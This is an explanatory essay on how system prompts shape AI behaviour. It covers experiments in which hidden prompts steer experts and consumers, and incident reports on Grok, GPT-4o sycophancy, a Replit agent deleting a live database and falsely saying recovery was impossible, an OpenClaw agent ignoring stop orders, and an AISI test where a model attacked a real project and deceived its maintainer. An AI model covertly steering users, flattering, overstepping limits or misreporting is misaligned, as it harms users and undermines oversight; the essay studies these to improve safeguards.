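A system prompt can also influence the people who work with the assistant. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the work and an expert still makes the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the company's researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 professionals who specialise in estimating causes and effects from data. Each used a coding agent, Claude Code, to work out whether an advisory programme had helped a fictional cooperative's farms, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

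On the way, participants had to make four choices for which both options were defensible. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare the farms' adjusted levels of productivity or their changes over time
- whether to study all member farms or only those in the programme
- whether to weight farms by production or count them equally

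A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. A system prompt that participants couldn't see told the agent to favour that option. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, the prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

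Because the lean was random, any link between it and the participants' choices must come from the agent. On the four choices, participants were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other one. With two options and equal weight on each lean, this means that they followed the agent in

½ · (1 + 0.72) = 0.86

or 86% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent leaned against them than if it agreed.

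The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the leans on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The agent seems to have influenced the outcome mainly through technical choices made before anyone discussed what to recommend. (The researchers describe this last analysis as exploratory.)

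Afterwards, most participants remembered their choices accurately, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Following the agent wasn't a mistake in itself, since both options were reasonable and its arguments were honest. The experts also had reason to trust it. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese site IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. But thousands of analysts using the same agent could make the same choices and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

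The experiment was small, took only about an hour, and had no real stakes. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters to them or touches their values. That seems likely, but this experiment can't show how much harder.

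Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. The 233 participants asked for advice on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Preferences shifted towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet in each kind of decision, more than three quarters of participants called these advisers helpful. If the kitchenware shop told its assistant to favour the kettle with the highest profit margin, customer ratings would probably not reveal it.

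Turner points out that asking users how much they relied on an assistant doesn't reveal its bias. A note that an analysis involved AI doesn't reveal it either, because the note leaves out which options the AI favoured. Publishing the system prompt would expose any bias written into it, and Lasser suggests that inspecting a company's prompts could become one of the best ways to check whether it acts on its stated values. But bias can also come from training, and the published prompt wouldn't show that.

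The researchers suggest that agents present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own, according to IT之家. Turner proposes adding a similar request to the agent's standing instructions, so that it names each choice and explains why the analyst might decide differently. A company could also have the assistant state any preference from its system prompt when it gives advice. The experiment can't show whether such a statement would make people less likely to follow the advice, because the participants didn't know the agent had been assigned a preference.

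## Incidents in which prompts failed or caused harm

The analysts in Anthropic's experiment didn't notice that a hidden prompt had given their coding agent a preference, but when somebody changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025, the public noticed the same day.

### Grok in May 2025

Grok replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In one case, a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

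xAI stated that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without permission at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but the person had got round it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI reversed the change, promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, and put Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

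In its statement, xAI didn't name the person responsible or mention any consequences for the staff involved. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). It didn't clarify whether the May change also caused Grok to question the death toll of the Holocaust. xAI also didn't release the added text. Grok gave users a version of it, but models often invent such details.

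Nobody outside xAI can tell what kind of failure this was without seeing the instruction's wording. Grok applied the instruction far too widely if it covered only questions about South Africa, but followed it correctly if it had no such condition.

### Grok in July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the line instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line that day, paused Grok's public replies and later apologised.

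xAI blamed a set of old instructions, not the new line that many reports blamed. In a statement covered in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally restored these instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

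An instruction to match a user's tone gives every user some control over the reply, so an extremist post leads to an extremist answer. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, made a similar point on 9 July when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". If the published line also contributed, Grok followed the line's permission to be politically incorrect but not its condition that claims be well substantiated.

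xAI deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. It also insisted that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, and this is the most doubtful part of its account. The same sentences would hardly make every model praise Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, considers it likely that Grok's training and the material it takes from X also played a role. Before xAI gave its explanation, the computer scientist Talia Ringer said that a real repair would probably require retraining and that changes to the prompt were only "Band-Aids", as quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

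### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI used a prompt as a stopgap for a fault in GPT-4o. An update on 25 April had made the model noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first fix was a new system prompt. Willison (2025) compared the old and new versions, which a hacker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences during the conversation, much like Grok's old instructions. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the launch prompt had caused unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote".

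The fix was apparently not enough, because OpenAI began to withdraw the whole update on 28 April and went back to an earlier version of the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine both its training methods and its system prompts. Its Model Spec already had a section against flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

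It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the prompt and how much from training. OpenAI changed the model and the prompt within a few days, and its public statements don't separate their effects. Separating them would require testing the old and new models, each with the old and new prompts. Harari's study of career conversations, in which GPT-4o kept praising people against its instructions, suggests that prompt wording alone has a limited effect on flattery.

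### The Replit database

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs programs. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change until further notice, but the agent deleted the application's live database.

The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. According to press reports, the agent had also added about 4,000 invented users to the application.

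Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to Fortune (2025), the company also improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. Like a check in code, the separation protects live data even when the agent ignores a freeze, because the agent can damage only the development database.

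Nobody has established why the agent ignored the freeze. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin asked, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. The remark about panicking, which headlines repeated as a confession, may not describe what caused the deletion. A model produces such an explanation afterwards, as a plausible continuation of an angry conversation. Reports that the agent invented data to cover up its mistake call for the same caution. Screenshots of its replies can't show whether Lemkin's instruction was still in the model's input when it deleted the database.

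### The OpenClaw inbox

The main explanation for a 2026 incident is the loss of an instruction. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta AI, asked it to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison records that the request ended with "don't action until I tell you to".

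The agent began deleting messages anyway. Within about three minutes, Yue sent it three stop orders from a phone, the last reading "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting messages until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it there.

Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation becomes too long for the model's context window. The agent had followed the instruction for some time on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left the instruction out. If Yue is right, the model no longer received the instruction, whereas in the tests of long conversations the rule stayed in the text.

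Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, which were the newest messages in the conversation. The program may not have passed them to the model until it had finished what it was doing.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had earlier described the program as unfinished, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The public accounts don't make clear whether the developers changed anything because of it. CoClaw, a small site about the program, notes that nobody has independently confirmed compaction as the cause or established Yue's exact setup. The AI Incident Database also qualifies its account, writing in the title of *Incident 1542* that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails.

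As a precaution against similar cases, a developer can still easily have the software keep "ask before deleting" outside the part of the conversation that it summarises and insert it again with every request. It's even safer to withhold the delete function until the user has approved a list of items to delete.

### A cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute

The best-documented case occurred in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In a hacking exercise, several models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, tried to get harmful code into a real software project, and deceived the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating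 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The original instructions didn't tell the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI also hadn't told them not to deceive people, and explained to Cyber Daily that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. A configuration error also left the exercise with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

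In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether one more sentence would repair this apparent omission. They took the summary that the model would have received after compaction, just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

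They measured two things, whether the model went on with the attack and what it answered when they asked it separately about the target:

| Added to the summary | Model's separate answer | Continued the attack |
|---|---|---|
| About four pieces of information | says about half the time that an attack would harm a real person and is out of scope | every time |
| All 16 pieces | usually says so | every time |
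| All 16 and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | not part of this comparison | 3 of 25 times |

The facts changed the model's answers but not its actions. The explicit ban changed its actions a great deal, but the model still failed in three of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 31%. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that a direct instruction helps more than an accurate checklist, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model to draw the obvious conclusion from a fact in the prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a ban would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where its effect may differ.

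In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported conclusions that allowed the model to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training.

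They also built 100 simulated exercises to see how other models behave. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that its function call results were fabricated.

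Anthropic said after the first disclosure that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI has since strengthened its security and monitoring and no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer Claude models attacked less. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised the exercise as a test of their conduct. They suspected a test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

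### From single cases to rates

A single case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. AISI took this view of its own incident, describing the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new" in a passage quoted by Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. A good report can also show how a failure came about, which gives developers something to test and repair. The six cases differ in how far outsiders can check that part:

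| Case | Who explained the cause | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI | public replies, but not the added instruction |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI | public replies, and instructions that xAI quoted |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | leaked prompts, with no proof that they are complete |
| Replit | Lemkin and Masad | screenshots and posts |
| OpenClaw | Yue | screenshots and posts |
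| AISI test | AISI and Anthropic | detailed reports with excerpts (the evaluation organisation METR is reviewing the transcripts) |

In most of these cases, the explanation comes from someone with an interest in it. A company may prefer to blame an employee or stray code rather than a model whose next version it is about to sell. The explanation may still be true, but outsiders have little evidence to test it against.

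Case reports can't show how often prompts fail. Let N be the number of conversations with an assistant, p the share in which it breaks an instruction, and q the chance that such a failure becomes public. Then

expected number of reports = N · p · q

An assistant that fails in 0.001% of 10 million conversations has 100 failures, and so does one that fails in 1% of 10,000 conversations. If one failure in 100 becomes a news story, there will be one story about each assistant, even though the second assistant's failure rate is a thousand times the first's.

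Some failures are also much more likely to be publicised than others. Grok made its mistakes publicly on X. Lemkin and Yue both posted about their own cases, and Yue's account spread widely. If the kitchenware shop's assistant wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer will probably just shop elsewhere. People also rarely post about agents that work as instructed, such as one that respects a code freeze. Published cases therefore over-represent failures that are dramatic, easy to recognise and visible to people with an audience.

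In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 overstepped the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. It was working on a hacking task with no apparent solution, with an open internet connection and no cyber safeguards, so that rate can't be applied to a refund assistant, or even to Mythos 5 with its safeguards on.

Even companies that search their own records can miss incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million isn't a failure rate, because the search included many transcripts of quite different work, and in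 most of those the model presumably had no opportunity to break into a real system.

Incident collections add their own errors. The OECD entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which is marked as AI-generated, mentions permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. The AI Incident Database lists many articles about the same deletion, but most seem to be based on the same few posts, so the number of articles isn't independent confirmation.

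Incident counts also combine different kinds of failure. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made this objection in Scientific American about the recent test incidents. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. The prompt incidents vary just as much. A stricter review of prompt changes might have prevented Grok's replies about South Africa, but it would not have protected Yue's inbox.

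The shop can estimate how often its own assistant breaks its rules in refund conversations by checking a random sample. If it reads 300 randomly chosen refund conversations and finds no breach, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, 300 conversations would contain no breaches only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).
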